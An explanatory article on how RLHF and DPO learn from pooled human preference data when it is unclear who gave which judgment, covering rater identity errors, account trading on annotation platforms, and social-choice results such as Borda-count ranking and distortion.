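# Learning human preferences when it is uncertain who gave which feedback

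## How preference learning works and what it means to know who answered

Preference learning trains AI systems on people's judgments about which of several outputs is better. Its best-known form for language models is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) lists GPT-4 and Claude among the models that developers aligned this way. Preference learning is useful because nobody knows how to write a formula for a good answer, but most people can choose between two answers.

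The judgments usually come from many people, and the training data often contain little or no information about who gave which judgment. How much this matters depends on how training uses the judgments.

### From a judgment to a trained model

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that the method could work with modern neural networks. Contractors watched two clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game, each one to two seconds long, and marked the one they preferred. Each judgment took three to five seconds on average. The database stored it as a triple of the two clips and the choice, without identifying the contractor.

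Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), at the AI company OpenAI, applied the method to a general-purpose language model in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Their procedure became standard. It starts with a prompt, and in their study OpenAI customers had typed most of these. The model writes several responses to the prompt, and a contractor ranks four to nine of them at a time. Each ranking splits into pairs, so nine responses give 36 judgments of the form "A is better than B".

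The developers then train a reward model on those pairs. This is a language model whose last layer outputs a single number, and training adjusts it until the responses people preferred tend to get the higher score. In the last stage, the language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to produce responses that score well. A penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point, because a model that changes too much may produce bad responses that score well.

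Contractors preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to answers from GPT-3, which had more than a hundred times as many parameters. About forty contractors had supplied the example answers and the rankings. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they had aligned the model to the stated preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly those contractors and the researchers, rather than to human values more broadly.

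Getting from choices to scores takes a formula that connects the two. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If r(A) is the reward of response A, then

P(A chosen over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here σ is the logistic function, and r(A) − r(B) is the reward gap, which is how much higher one person, or one fitted model, rates A than B. With a gap of 0 the person picks A half the time, with a gap of 1 about 73% of the time, and with a gap of 3 about 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this with Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' points gives the probability that one beats the other. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Only gaps enter the formula, so a score is meaningful only relative to other scores, and adding ten points to every response's score changes nothing.

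*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, a method that trains a language model on preference comparisons without an explicit reward model. DPO expresses the reward of a response as the logarithm of how much more probable the response is under the trained model than under the starting model. Putting this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula turns training into a single classification task on the recorded comparisons. Each comparison still consists of a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one, so the question of who gave which judgment applies to DPO as well as to reward models.

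The standard Bradley–Terry model describes one person's choices. In their statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out that fitting it to many people's judgments assumes the same choice probabilities for everyone. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. The remaining disagreements would be noise if the contractors all shared one reward function, but they could equally be consistent differences in taste. The agreement rate alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

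OpenAI also split the contractors into five groups, trained reward models on the rankings of four groups and tested them on the fifth. The reward models predicted 69.6% of the choices of contractors whose rankings they had not trained on, against 72.4% for those whose rankings they had. The small drop suggests that these contractors had a good deal in common, but it is weak evidence about anyone else because OpenAI had selected them with a screening test. The experiment also required a record of who had ranked what, so this information can be available even though the formula for training the reward model has no term for it.

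Knowing who gave each answer solves only some of the problems with preference data. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) identifies three assumptions in the standard interpretation of such data: that each person has a preference about the responses, that the task captures it, and that pooling recovers the true signal where people disagree. Knowing who answered helps mainly with the third. If a contractor had no preference and clicked at random, knowing who they are does not reveal one, though a second answer from the same person to the same question may show that the first was random.

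### Person, account and type

"Who answered" can mean several things. Suppose Ana rates chatbot answers for a data company, which stores her judgments under the account rater_17. On some evenings her flatmate Ben works on the same account. Ana also rates for a second company, where she is rater_52, and both companies sell their data to the same developer. Ana likes short answers and Ben likes thorough ones, and many thousands of other people share each preference.

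This example involves two people, two accounts and two types, which do not match one another. The person is the human who made the judgment. The account is the identifier under which a company stores it. The type is a group of people with similar preferences, here those who prefer short answers or those who prefer thorough ones. Types are the least concrete of the three. Researchers introduce them because, as Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) explain in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, learning a separate reward function for every individual is impractical with finite data. Researchers often choose the number of types.

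For training, the most useful thing to know is often the respondent's type. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgment but is not an input to the reward model. It gives the hypothetical example of a chatbot for college applicants, whose developer asks customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Most customers come from richer families and would rather see something else, so the chatbot learns to leave the grant out, which seriously harms the few who need it. It would have helped to know each customer's income, or to have enough of their other answers to guess it, but a list of names alone would not have helped.

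### Degrees of identity information

A feedback record can contain anything from a bare triple to a detailed profile of the person who answered, and recording even slightly more about that person changes what a developer can learn.

At the low end, the data do not identify the rater at all. Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026) formalize this case in *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*. For each question, one of N annotators answers according to their own reward function, and the dataset records the two options and the answer but not which annotator gave it. They expect such data when identities are unavailable, have been anonymized, or cannot be reliably linked to the labels.

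The next step up is the linked pair, two judgments known to come from the same person, even if we don't know who that person is. When raters split 50–50 on a question, everyone may be torn, or half may firmly want A and the other half B. Single anonymous answers look identical in both cases. Asking each person twice distinguishes them, because torn raters will contradict themselves about half the time and firm ones will not. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that repeats of this kind measure the lasting part of a disagreement, which single anonymous choices leave undetermined. The two judgments can also concern different questions. Shirali and colleagues build a corrected version of DPO from pairs in which one person judged two different comparisons.

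A lasting pseudonym, such as "rater_17", links everything under one account without anyone having to know who the rater is. If each account holds enough judgments, a developer can fit a reward model to each. If not, the developer can sort accounts into types and fit one reward model per type. Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026) grouped workers by type in *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, using a dataset of Reddit post summaries with a unique ID for every worker, and report that the separate reward models improved win rates.

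Finally, a record may include known attributes, such as country, age, income, profession, or answers to a questionnaire. Liu and colleagues describe models in which a rater's reliability, or the reward function itself, depends on such background information. Attributes do not always provide the information that pseudonyms do. A dataset can list every rater's country without showing whether two judgments from Brazil came from the same person. Country is also a useful proxy for a rater's type only to the extent that preferences about chatbot answers differ by country, which one has to check for each question.

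### Errors in the record, and changes in who answers

All of this supposes that the identity information is right. It can go wrong in four ways.

- A missing identity is a judgment with no account attached. When this holds for a whole dataset and the developer trains on everything together, the result is pooled feedback.
- A merged identity is one account that holds the judgments of several people, like rater_17.
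- A split identity is one person whose judgments sit under several accounts, like Ana's under rater_17 and rater_52.
- A misattributed judgment is one stored under an account whose holder did not give it.

Account sharing and misattribution overlap. If rater_17 is officially Ana's account, the judgments Ben makes on it in the evenings are also misattributed. The separate term is still useful because misattribution can happen without sharing, for instance when a faulty database merge files a stranger's answers under Ana's account. The two problems need different repairs because a shared account repeatedly mixes the same few people's answers, while a faulty merge can scatter errors across the whole dataset.

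The effect of an error in recording who answered depends on the learning method. Kalra and colleagues have a second version of their method for data with known annotators. It trains a network to treat two behaviours as similar if the same annotator preferred them, and as dissimilar if different annotators did. If Ana's two accounts were recorded as two annotators, the network would learn to treat behaviours she preferred under one account as dissimilar to those she preferred under the other. A method that doesn't use account information would be unaffected.

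A changing rater population is a separate problem that arises even with a perfect record of who answered. The rater population is the people whose judgments enter the data in a given period, along with each group's share. Suppose raters who prefer short answers pick the shorter response 80% of the time and everyone else picks it 30% of the time. If the first group makes up 70% of raters in spring, the shorter response wins 65% of comparisons. If a new contract brings in other people and that group's share falls to 40%, the shorter response wins 50%, even though no rater's preferences have changed.

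People also change their minds. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists "annotator drift", labels that change over time, as a source of error in preference data and recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits. In pooled feedback, a change in raters' preferences looks the same as a change in who is rating, because the data show only that short answers win less often than before. Lasting pseudonyms help to separate the two, because one can compare rater_17 in spring with rater_17 in autumn, provided the same person is still using the account.

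### Unknown types and unknown people

Much of the research on disagreement among raters calls the annotators "unknown" or "unobserved" when only each annotator's type is unknown. The data still records which account gave each judgment, and the methods rely on this to know exactly which judgments came from the same annotator.

*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) states that it assumes "no access to annotator identities or group labels", but its algorithm needs to know which choices came from the same annotator. Every comparison in the dataset has a field for the annotator who made it. The algorithm is a mixture model that assigns each annotator a probability of belonging to each type, calculated by multiplying the likelihoods of all of that annotator's choices. The stated assumption is defensible where it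 appears, because it introduces a proof about people who each answer a single question, so there are no other judgments to link. But the method does not run on anonymous data with many judgments per person, which could mislead a reader who took the statement as a description of the algorithm.

*RE-PO* (2025) estimates how reliable each annotator is. It assumes that every comparison has a correct answer, which annotators sometimes miss, and it also requires a record of which annotator gave each label.

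A small calculation shows how much it helps to know which judgments came from the same person. Suppose there are two equally common types of rater, one that picks the shorter answer 80% of the time and one that picks it 20% of the time. If an account picked the shorter answer in eight of ten judgments, the odds are 4,096 to 1 that it belongs to the first type. Without account names, each judgment has to be classified on its own, with odds of 4 to 1 for one type or the other, and a million more anonymous judgments would not improve those odds. Account names can also mislead if people share an account. If Ana picks the shorter answer five times and Ben picks the longer one five times under the same name, the odds are even, because the calculation treats them as one undecided rater.

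Better methods for finding types therefore do not fix a bad record of accounts, and some depend on a good one. A developer with real feedback data is likely to face several of these errors at once and cannot address them all. The developer needs to know which errors change what the system learns and what can be done about each.

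## How rater identities get lost, shared or mixed up in practice

A missing identity is the easiest error to document, because anyone can check whether a public dataset has a column that identifies the rater. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues note in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) that large preference datasets are often anonymous or hold too few comparisons from each person. Both problems occur among the best-known public datasets.

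### Which public datasets record the rater

HH-RLHF is a set of comparisons that the AI company Anthropic released in 2022. A copy on the data site Baselight has two columns, one for the chosen response and one for the rejected response, and neither identifies the rater. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) counts 169,352 comparisons in HH-RLHF from 115 annotators. That is nearly 1,500 each on average, so researchers could probably have learned a good deal about every annotator if the comparisons had been labeled with pseudonyms.

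Two later datasets do record who gave each rating. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people through the research platform Prolific and linked each rating to a pseudonymous ID and a detailed profile. *Cultivating Pluralism* introduced Community Alignment, which has 3,603 annotators from five countries. Its organizers gave 2,582 of the prompts to at least ten people each, so researchers can compare different people's answers to the same question.

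Three to five annotators judged each pair of responses in Nvidia's HelpSteer3-Preference dataset on a scale from −3 to 3. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, averaged the three judgments that agreed most and dropped the pair if those three differed by more than two points. They took such disagreement as a sign that the task was too subjective or that annotators had missed something. But this filtering can also remove the judgments of a rater with unusual tastes, and adding rater IDs afterwards would not recover them.

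| Dataset | Comparisons | Raters | Rater identifier | Judgments per rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (2022) | 169,352 | 115 | No | about 1,470 (average) |
| Chatbot Arena, first release (2023) | 33,000 | about 13,000 | Anonymized user ID | about 2.5 (average) |
| PRISM (2024) | 27,172 | 1,500 | Pseudonym and profile | 19 (median) |
| HelpSteer3-Preference (2025) | 40,476 | over 6,400 | None described | about 19 kept (average) |
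| Community Alignment (2025) | 233,319 | 3,603 | Yes | 67 (median) |
| Chatbot Arena, 140K release (2025) | 135,634 | Not stated | Session data only | Unknown |

Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors compare the answers of two AI models and vote for one. Its first data release includes a user identifier, but this adds little with only two or three votes per user. With the earlier example's two types, who pick the shorter answer 80% and 20% of the time, a user's two votes would conflict 32% of the time and leave the two types equally likely. The average was still below three votes per user by January 2024, when *Chatbot Arena* (2024) reports a total of around 240,000 votes from over 90,000 users.

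Ratings can also depend on which company supplied the raters. For HelpSteer3-Preference, the data-labelling company Scale AI supplied raters for the general, science and coding parts, and the company Translated supplied them for the multilingual part. Scale AI's raters gave strong verdicts more often, while Translated's more often called one response only slightly better. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its raters to judge more firmly, or that the multilingual prompts were easier. The two groups saw different prompts, so it isn't possible to tell from the verdicts alone which explanation is right.

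### Identifiers removed to protect privacy

Some publishers remove identifiers on purpose, and what a developer loses depends on how they do it. If they delete the rater column, the developer no longer knows which judgments came from the same person. A lasting pseudonym keeps those judgments linked, and so can hashing, which turns an identifier into a scrambled code, if the same input always gives the same code. Suh and Chang (2026), in *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, study seven collections of conversations with chatbots, including one whose publishers hashed users' internet addresses before release.

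The 140K release of Chatbot Arena is described as vote records with session metadata, with no mention of a user ID. Session data may link the votes someone casts in one sitting, but probably not votes by the same person in different weeks. A developer who treated each session as a separate rater would count every returning visitor as more than one person.

Because PRISM gave participants lasting pseudonyms, a later study could link their new answers to their old ones. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) did this for 530 participants, with their consent, two years after the original study. The researchers had trained one model that used each participant's ID to adapt to that person's preferences, and another on everyone's pooled preferences. Participants then compared four models without knowing which was which. They chose the individually adapted model's first response in 31.8% of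 trials and the pooled model's in 28.5%, compared with 25% expected by chance.

The small gap suggests that knowing who gave each rating did not help this method much. That may not hold in general, because the median PRISM participant supplied only 19 comparisons, mostly about their own prompts. The researchers also needed the identifiers to run the test.

### One identifier for several people

Even when a dataset has user identifiers, each one may not stand for a person. Chatbot Arena let anyone vote without registering, according to *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). LMSYS's announcement of the first data release, *Chatbot Arena Conversation Dataset Release* (2023), mentions an anonymized user ID and "over 13K users". The dataset description, *chatbot_arena_conversations*, lists the source as 13,000 unique IP addresses, which identify internet connections.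 The matching figures suggest that each "user" is an IP address.

People in the same household or office often share an IP address, so their votes would merge under one ID. Someone who votes at home and again over a mobile network would probably be split across two IDs. Merging can't have affected many judgments in this dataset because each ID has so few votes, but it would matter more in a product that collects feedback from the same address for years.

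Feedback from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in chatbot products has the same problem. The developer can see which login the feedback came from, but a family may share one subscription and colleagues may share an office account. Some people also have separate logins for work and home. There is little public evidence on how often people share chatbot logins, so the size of this problem is unknown.

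### Traded and shared annotation accounts

Paid annotation platforms check workers' documents before letting them start, but some set pay by local wages. An account registered in Europe or the United States can therefore earn much more than one registered in Kenya or India, which gives workers in lower-paid countries a reason to rent or buy the higher-paid accounts.

In AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*, reporters Michael Bird and Nathan Schepers investigate this trade, focusing on Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI, whose customers have included OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft. Posing as a Spanish resident called Bartolome, they joined a messaging group of about 1,000 members. One member wanted to open an Outlier account in Bartolome's name, and said he prepared ten such accounts for work every day. The reporters stopped when the platform asked for photo ID. They also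 tried to buy an account from another member, who took $70, then $30 more, then demanded another $50 and never handed over the account.

In a second test, they posed as Tudor, a Romanian offering 40% of an account's earnings to anyone who would do the work on it. They spoke to six people in Kenya. One said the owner of a Canadian account already gave him 50%, and another said he had been working on an Italian account. A third, who said he managed a team of workers, complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts.

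The reporters asked Outlier whether it could be sure the people who signed up were the ones doing the tasks. A spokesperson did not answer directly, but said that every contributor must pass identity verification and that the company investigates flagged accounts and deactivates them when necessary. An American student who works for Outlier in Germany told the reporters that the company had begun banning many more people.

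Much of this evidence comes from people with something to sell, and the one attempted purchase ended in a scam. However, a separate Business Insider investigation supports it. According to the passages quoted in Briefly's *AI training is booming*, the investigation found at least 100 Facebook groups selling access to real and fake AI training accounts, and Meta removed about 40 groups and pieces of content after the reporters raised the matter. Internal documents showed that Scale AI had been fighting fraudulent and duplicate accounts for years.

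The effect of this trade on the data depends on who works on the account. If one worker in Nairobi takes over a Canadian account completely, every judgment they give is misattributed to the registered holder, but the judgments all still come from one person. A method that relies only on which judgments belong together will work as before, while one that groups raters by country will count the worker as Canadian. If the owner keeps working on the account too, or a team takes turns, the account becomes a merged identity. AlgorithmWatch also describes families who share one account, with each member completing tasks when they have time.

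A worker who moves between rented accounts appears as several raters. This can also happen without account trading. *The Secret Life of Data Labelers* describes workers who keep several accounts in case a platform suspends one.

Academic datasets depend on the same kind of accounts. The reporters also saw Prolific accounts for sale, and PRISM's participants came from Prolific. Nothing suggests that traded accounts were used in PRISM, but Kirk and colleagues found participants from countries where they had set up no study. They mention outdated or incorrect Prolific details as a possible reason.

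Platforms have long tried to stop workers from sharing accounts or using false identities. At the start of 2020, Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, described its measures in *Important updates on MTurk marketplace integrity, Worker identity and Requester tools*. American workers had to provide official identification, and phone verification helped ensure that each account was unique. Amazon audited accounts for false or reused identities, worked to shut down websites where people traded accounts, and suspended anyone it caught sharing one. It admitted that it could not identify every bad actor right away.

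Documents and phone numbers, which also raise privacy complaints, mainly establish who opened an account. They are weaker evidence of who is using it at a given time. Amazon also monitored workers' devices and locations, which provides better evidence of the current user but might not distinguish two people who share a computer at home.

### Raters who let an AI answer

A rater who passes every identity check can still submit judgments made by another person or by an AI. Cox (2026) spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects for *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, an article on the news site 404 Media. Some of these projects can include more than ten thousand contractors, according to an internal document. Two of the three said that people had lost their jobs for using AI in their work. One contractor admitted using AI and shared what they presented as a termination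 letter, which questioned the "authenticity" of their work. Another said that "in a group of thousands there are tons that have been caught".

Two of the contractors worked for Mercor, a company that hires people to train AI models. Mercor told Cox that its contracts prohibit using language models on projects, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so. According to an internal document, AI detection tools are unreliable, and reviewers should judge the overall pattern of a contractor's work. This is easier when they know which submissions came from the same contractor, so good account records help even though the problem here is AI use rather than a false account.

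An earlier case involved a Scale AI programme that trained Google's systems between March 2023 and April 2024. According to internal documents obtained by the magazine Inc. and described by Futurism, contributors flooded the programme with spam, including gibberish and "GPT-generated thought processes".

When a rater consults a chatbot, the right account is recorded and its holder submitted the work, but the judgment may not be theirs. Of the four errors, this is closest to the misattributed judgment. Raters who consult the same chatbot will tend to agree with one another, so a mixture model might group them as a separate type whose preferences are really the chatbot's. A developer who wanted to represent every type would then include the chatbot's preferences as well.

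Bad judgments can also come from correctly identified raters. A fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox that they either chose at random or deliberately picked the worst response. The contractor gave both kinds of answer under their own account. Random choices pull the measured preference towards an even split, while deliberately wrong ones push it towards the worse response. Knowing exactly who answered would not correct either kind, though it could help a developer find the contractor.

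### How common the errors are

Nobody has published a rate of identity error for a leading laboratory's preference data, and the available figures can't be used to calculate one. A hundred Facebook groups or 40 blocked accounts could be a small or a large share of the workforce, and neither figure shows how many judgments came from the accounts involved. Counts of people caught also rise when enforcement improves, even if cheating stays the same.

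The rate would also differ from one error to another. A laboratory with no duplicate accounts might still have many contractors who paste in a chatbot's opinion, and a laboratory that has stopped both practices might have released its data without rater IDs. A developer who cannot measure these rates can still work out how common an error would have to be to change what the reward model learns.

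## What a single reward model learns from pooled feedback

A single reward model trained on everyone's judgments gives each response one score, even when people disagree about the response. The scores therefore combine people's preferences, usually in a way that nobody chose. Even with only two responses, the scores can favour the one that people value less on average.

### A worked example

Suppose response A opens with a joke and response B is the same answer without it. Seventy percent of people mildly enjoy the joke and value A over B by 1 unit. The other 30% find it offensive and value B over A by 4 units. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, someone who enjoys the joke picks A with probability σ(1) ≈ 0.731, and someone who is offended picks A with probability σ(−4) ≈ 0.018. The share of all judgments that favour A is then

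0.7 × 0.731 + 0.3 × 0.018 ≈ 0.517.

Training adjusts the fitted reward gap g until the predicted share of judgments preferring A, σ(g), equals 0.517, which gives g = ln(0.517 / 0.483) ≈ +0.07. The fitted model therefore assigns A a slightly higher reward, even though the average reward gap is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5, meaning B has the higher average reward. Collecting more judgments would not help, because 0.517 is already the exact share for the whole population.

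Nobody in this population has a reward gap of 0.07. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) describes a reward model fitted this way as representing a "mythical user", the imaginary person whose preferences best explain everyone's choices.

The last stage of training can magnify even a gap of 0.07. With the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, ideal training multiplies the odds of A against B by e^(g/w), where g is the gap and w is the weight of the penalty. If w is 0.1, the fitted gap roughly doubles the odds of A. Training on the average gap would instead multiply the odds of B by about 150.

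With these strengths of preference, the fitted model wrongly favours A over B when the people who enjoy the joke make up between about 68% and 80% of the population. Below that range, the pooled judgments and the average both favour B, and above it, both favour A.

### Why strong preferences count for little

The logistic curve is steep in the middle and nearly flat at the ends. The first unit of reward gap raises a person's chance of picking the response they prefer by 23 percentage points, while widening the gap from 4 to 5 adds only about one. Someone who hates the joke can at most pick B every time, and the offended people already come close to that.

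If their gap were 40 instead of 4, the pooled share for A would fall only from 0.517 to 0.512. The fitted gap would stay positive at about +0.05, while the average gap would drop to −11.3. In *The Sign Estimator*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) analyse nearly the same example and conclude that the harm to the population as a whole can be arbitrarily large.

They also derive a more general result for reward models that score a response by adding up its features, each multiplied by a weight. If the differences between the compared responses follow a normal distribution, the pooled fit points in the same direction as a weighted average of people's preferences. Each person's weight in that average is the average variance of their choices, which is p(1 − p) for a choice made with probability p, so people who are nearly certain of their choices have little influence on the fit. On the joke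 comparison, the variance is 0.197 for someone who enjoys the joke, about eleven times the 0.018 for someone who is offended.

Choices still contain information about intensity. If a developer fitted a model only to many judgments from one offended person, a 98.2% share for B would convert back into a gap of 4. The developer could do this for everyone and then average the gaps. Pooling instead averages the choice probabilities first and then converts the result into a gap, which can give a different answer because the curve is not a straight line.

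### Ranking by Borda count

When there are two responses, the fitted model gives the higher reward to whichever wins more judgments. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved in 2023 that when there are more than two, pooled preference learning ranks them by Borda count. This is the share of comparisons a response wins against alternatives drawn from the dataset, averaged over people. Apart from its scale, it matches the Borda count used in elections, where a candidate earns a point each time a voter ranks them above another candidate.

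Training ends when changing a response's score no longer improves the fit. At that point, the response's predicted win rate, averaged over the alternatives, equals its actual win rate. A response with a higher score has a higher predicted win rate against every alternative, so the scores rank the responses in the same order as their actual win rates.

Shirali and colleagues extended the result to DPO, where the reward implied by the trained model ranks responses in the same way.

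Their example about summary length shows what this can lead to. Three types of people are equally common. One strongly prefers long summaries, another strongly prefers short ones, and the third slightly prefers medium ones. The win rates in the table follow from the Bradley–Terry formula.

| Summary | Reward for people who like long | Reward for people who like short | Reward for people who like medium | Average reward | Win rate against the other two |
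|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 | 49.8% |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 50.3% |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 | 49.8% |

Medium summaries have the lowest average reward but the highest Borda count. For example, two of the three types mildly prefer a medium summary to a long one, and the third type's strong preference for the long one counts as little more than an ordinary vote. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests that this may be one reason, in addition to deliberate safety training, why some chatbots feel like "the safe average". This is a prediction from the theory, and bland answers could easily have other explanations.

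The Borda count also differs from majority rule. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives the example of five people choosing a colour. Three rank blue first, then red, then green. The other two rank red first, then green, then blue. Blue beats each of the other colours by three votes to two, but red wins seven individual comparisons to blue's six, because nobody puts red last. A reward model trained on these comparisons would give red the highest score.

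The Borda result assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can give any score to any response. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) points out that the Borda count at least respects unanimity: if everyone prefers one response to another, it ranks higher. But according to *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026), a model whose score is a weighted sum of fixed features can rank a response above one that everybody prefers, even when trained optimally. Real reward models are large neural networks and much more flexible, but they still have to score new responses by generalizing from the ones people compared, so the Borda count describes them only approximately.

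### The choice of alternatives can change the ranking

A response's win rate depends on which responses it is compared with. The ranking the reward model learns can therefore change when a developer shows people different alternatives, even if nobody's preferences change.

Shirali and colleagues illustrate this with two equally common types of people and three responses. The first response is worth 6 to the first type and 3 to the second, the second response is worth 1 and 9, and the third is worth 4 to both. The second response has the highest average reward and narrowly beats the first in direct comparisons. But the first beats the third 57% of the time, compared with 52% for the second. DPO ranks the second response above the first when the third makes up 2% of the sampled alternatives, but reverses that order at 4%.

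More data would not remove this effect. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, explain where it comes from. If one set of scores can reproduce all the pooled choice shares, training finds it regardless of how often each pair appears. If no set can, which is common when people disagree, training finds the closest match, giving more weight to pairs that appear more often. In language model training, the compared responses usually come from a language model, so a developer who switches models may get a different ranking from the same people.

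Shirali and colleagues examined how often this could happen with real opinions, using 19 surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organization. They treated each answer option as a response and divided the participants into types by political leaning. They estimated how much each type valued an option from the share of that type who chose it, then calculated the Borda counts under different ways of sampling the options.

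Changing the sampling altered the ranking in 306 of 1,519 questions (20%), and changed which option came first in 136 (9% of all questions). For half of the questions whose ranking could change, shifting less than 23% of the sampling probability between options was enough to change it.

One question asked how likely people were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. With uniform sampling, "not too likely" had the highest Borda count, though each political group ranked it only second or third. "Not at all likely" had the highest average reward. Shifting 20% of the sampling probability changed which answer had the highest Borda count.

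These figures measure how often the ranking could change, not how often it would, because the researchers searched each question for the smallest change in sampling that would reorder the options. A developer would not be looking for one. The survey participants also never compared options in pairs. However, sorting people by political leaning alone hides disagreement within each group, which could make the estimates too low.

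### How far the result can fall short

Gölz and colleagues measure the damage with a ratio they call distortion. It is the best average utility any system could achieve divided by the average utility the trained system achieves, for the population where this ratio is highest. A distortion of 1 would mean that pooling never lowers average utility, and a distortion of 2 would mean that it could cut average utility to half of the best possible.

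They put everyone's utilities on a scale from 0 to 1 and multiply them by a number β before applying the Bradley–Terry formula. A higher β means people choose more consistently. If people pick their least favourite response over their favourite 1% of the time, β is about 4.6.

Without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, the distortion of RLHF is at most

((β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)))².

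For β = 4.6 this is about 5.5, so even in the worst case people get at least 18% of the achievable average utility. Gölz and colleagues also prove that the distortion of RLHF is larger than the expression inside the outer brackets, which is about 2.3 here. Some of this loss is unavoidable, because no method can guarantee a distortion below 2.3 if each person gives only one comparison. Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a model to do well in comparisons against any rival, matches this bound exactly. DPO has the same distortion as RLHF.

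The guarantee for RLHF no longer holds when the penalty is included, as it is in practice. RLHF's distortion can then grow exponentially with β. The proof uses an example with three responses. Most people like one of them best, and nearly all the comparisons in the data involve it, but the starting model hardly ever writes it. Because of the penalty, training can't make it common, so the choice is effectively between the other two. The data contain few direct comparisons of those two, and their scores depend almost entirely on how each does against the favourite. A tiny minority that loves one of them can give it a slightly better record in those comparisons, even though the other is far better on average. If the developer also chooses the two responses in each pair together rather than independently, the distortion has no upper limit.

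This example requires a large mismatch between the responses people compared and the responses the starting model tends to write. The mismatch should be smaller in standard RLHF, where a model writes the compared responses. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad the distortion can get without this mismatch. They also apply their results to Chatbot Arena, which ranks AI models with the same Bradley–Terry fit. The top-ranked model could be much less useful on average than a lower-ranked one. The site also shows new and highly ranked models more often, so its pairs are not independent.

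Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) prove in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* that rules which give each person's choices a fixed weight and ignore how strong their preferences are can lose almost all the achievable welfare. This can happen when a few people care a lot about something and a large majority weakly wants the opposite, as in the joke example but more extreme. Such cases may be rare in practice. When they estimated individual preferences in four datasets, covering kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and the chatbot answers in Community Alignment, the pattern did not generally appear and the loss was limited.

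Simulations suggest that pooling causes a moderate number of errors. Aouad and colleagues simulated people with AI personas calibrated to real users, and found that standard training disagreed with the average preference in 12% of comparisons. Shirali and colleagues relabelled HH-RLHF using three simulated types of people who preferred different response lengths. A reward model trained on the pooled labels disagreed with the average reward on 10.4% of test pairs. Neither figure measures how much the errors harm the people they disadvantage.

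### Whether the average is the right target

A developer might reply that a result close to what the majority wants is fine, or even better than the average. Public institutions often count votes without asking how strongly people feel. In an average, a few fanatics with a reward gap of 1,000 would outweigh everyone else. Siththaranjan and colleagues, who regard the average as a natural target, acknowledge that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences "could be quite dangerous".

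Reward gaps also may not measure what a developer should care about. In the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 4 means that someone picks the same response 98% of the time. They might do so because the joke hurts them, or because they read carefully and have a consistent but minor preference. Averaging the gaps would then give careful raters more influence than careless ones who have just as much at stake.

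Ignoring intensity also makes a system harder to manipulate. If a developer asked people how strongly they felt and averaged the answers, anyone could gain influence by exaggerating. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that nobody gains by lying under pooled training if raters always pick the response they prefer and the finished model gives each answer about as often as people chose it. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that the Borda count gives people a reason to misreport, but the two results concern different uses of the scores. When a system always gives the highest-scoring answer, people can help their favourite by voting against its closest rival, even when they prefer that rival to the other answer in the comparison.

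That difference also affects how much harm pooling does. Compared with a coin toss between the two answers, a model that told the joke 51.7% of the time would leave people less than 0.01 units worse off on average, while one that always told it would leave them 0.25 units worse off. Most of the harm in the example therefore comes from optimizing hard for a narrow lead.

These are good reasons not to treat the average as the only legitimate target, but weaker reasons to pool feedback. The Borda count doesn't reliably give a developer majority rule, as the colour example shows, and the winner can change depending on which alternatives are sampled. Pooling also doesn't give everyone an equal vote, because people who submit more judgments count for more.

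In some cases, too, few developers would want the majority to win. In another of Shirali and colleagues' examples, 90% of people slightly prefer a response that the other 10% find offensive, and DPO favours the offensive response. The Pell Grant example has the same structure.

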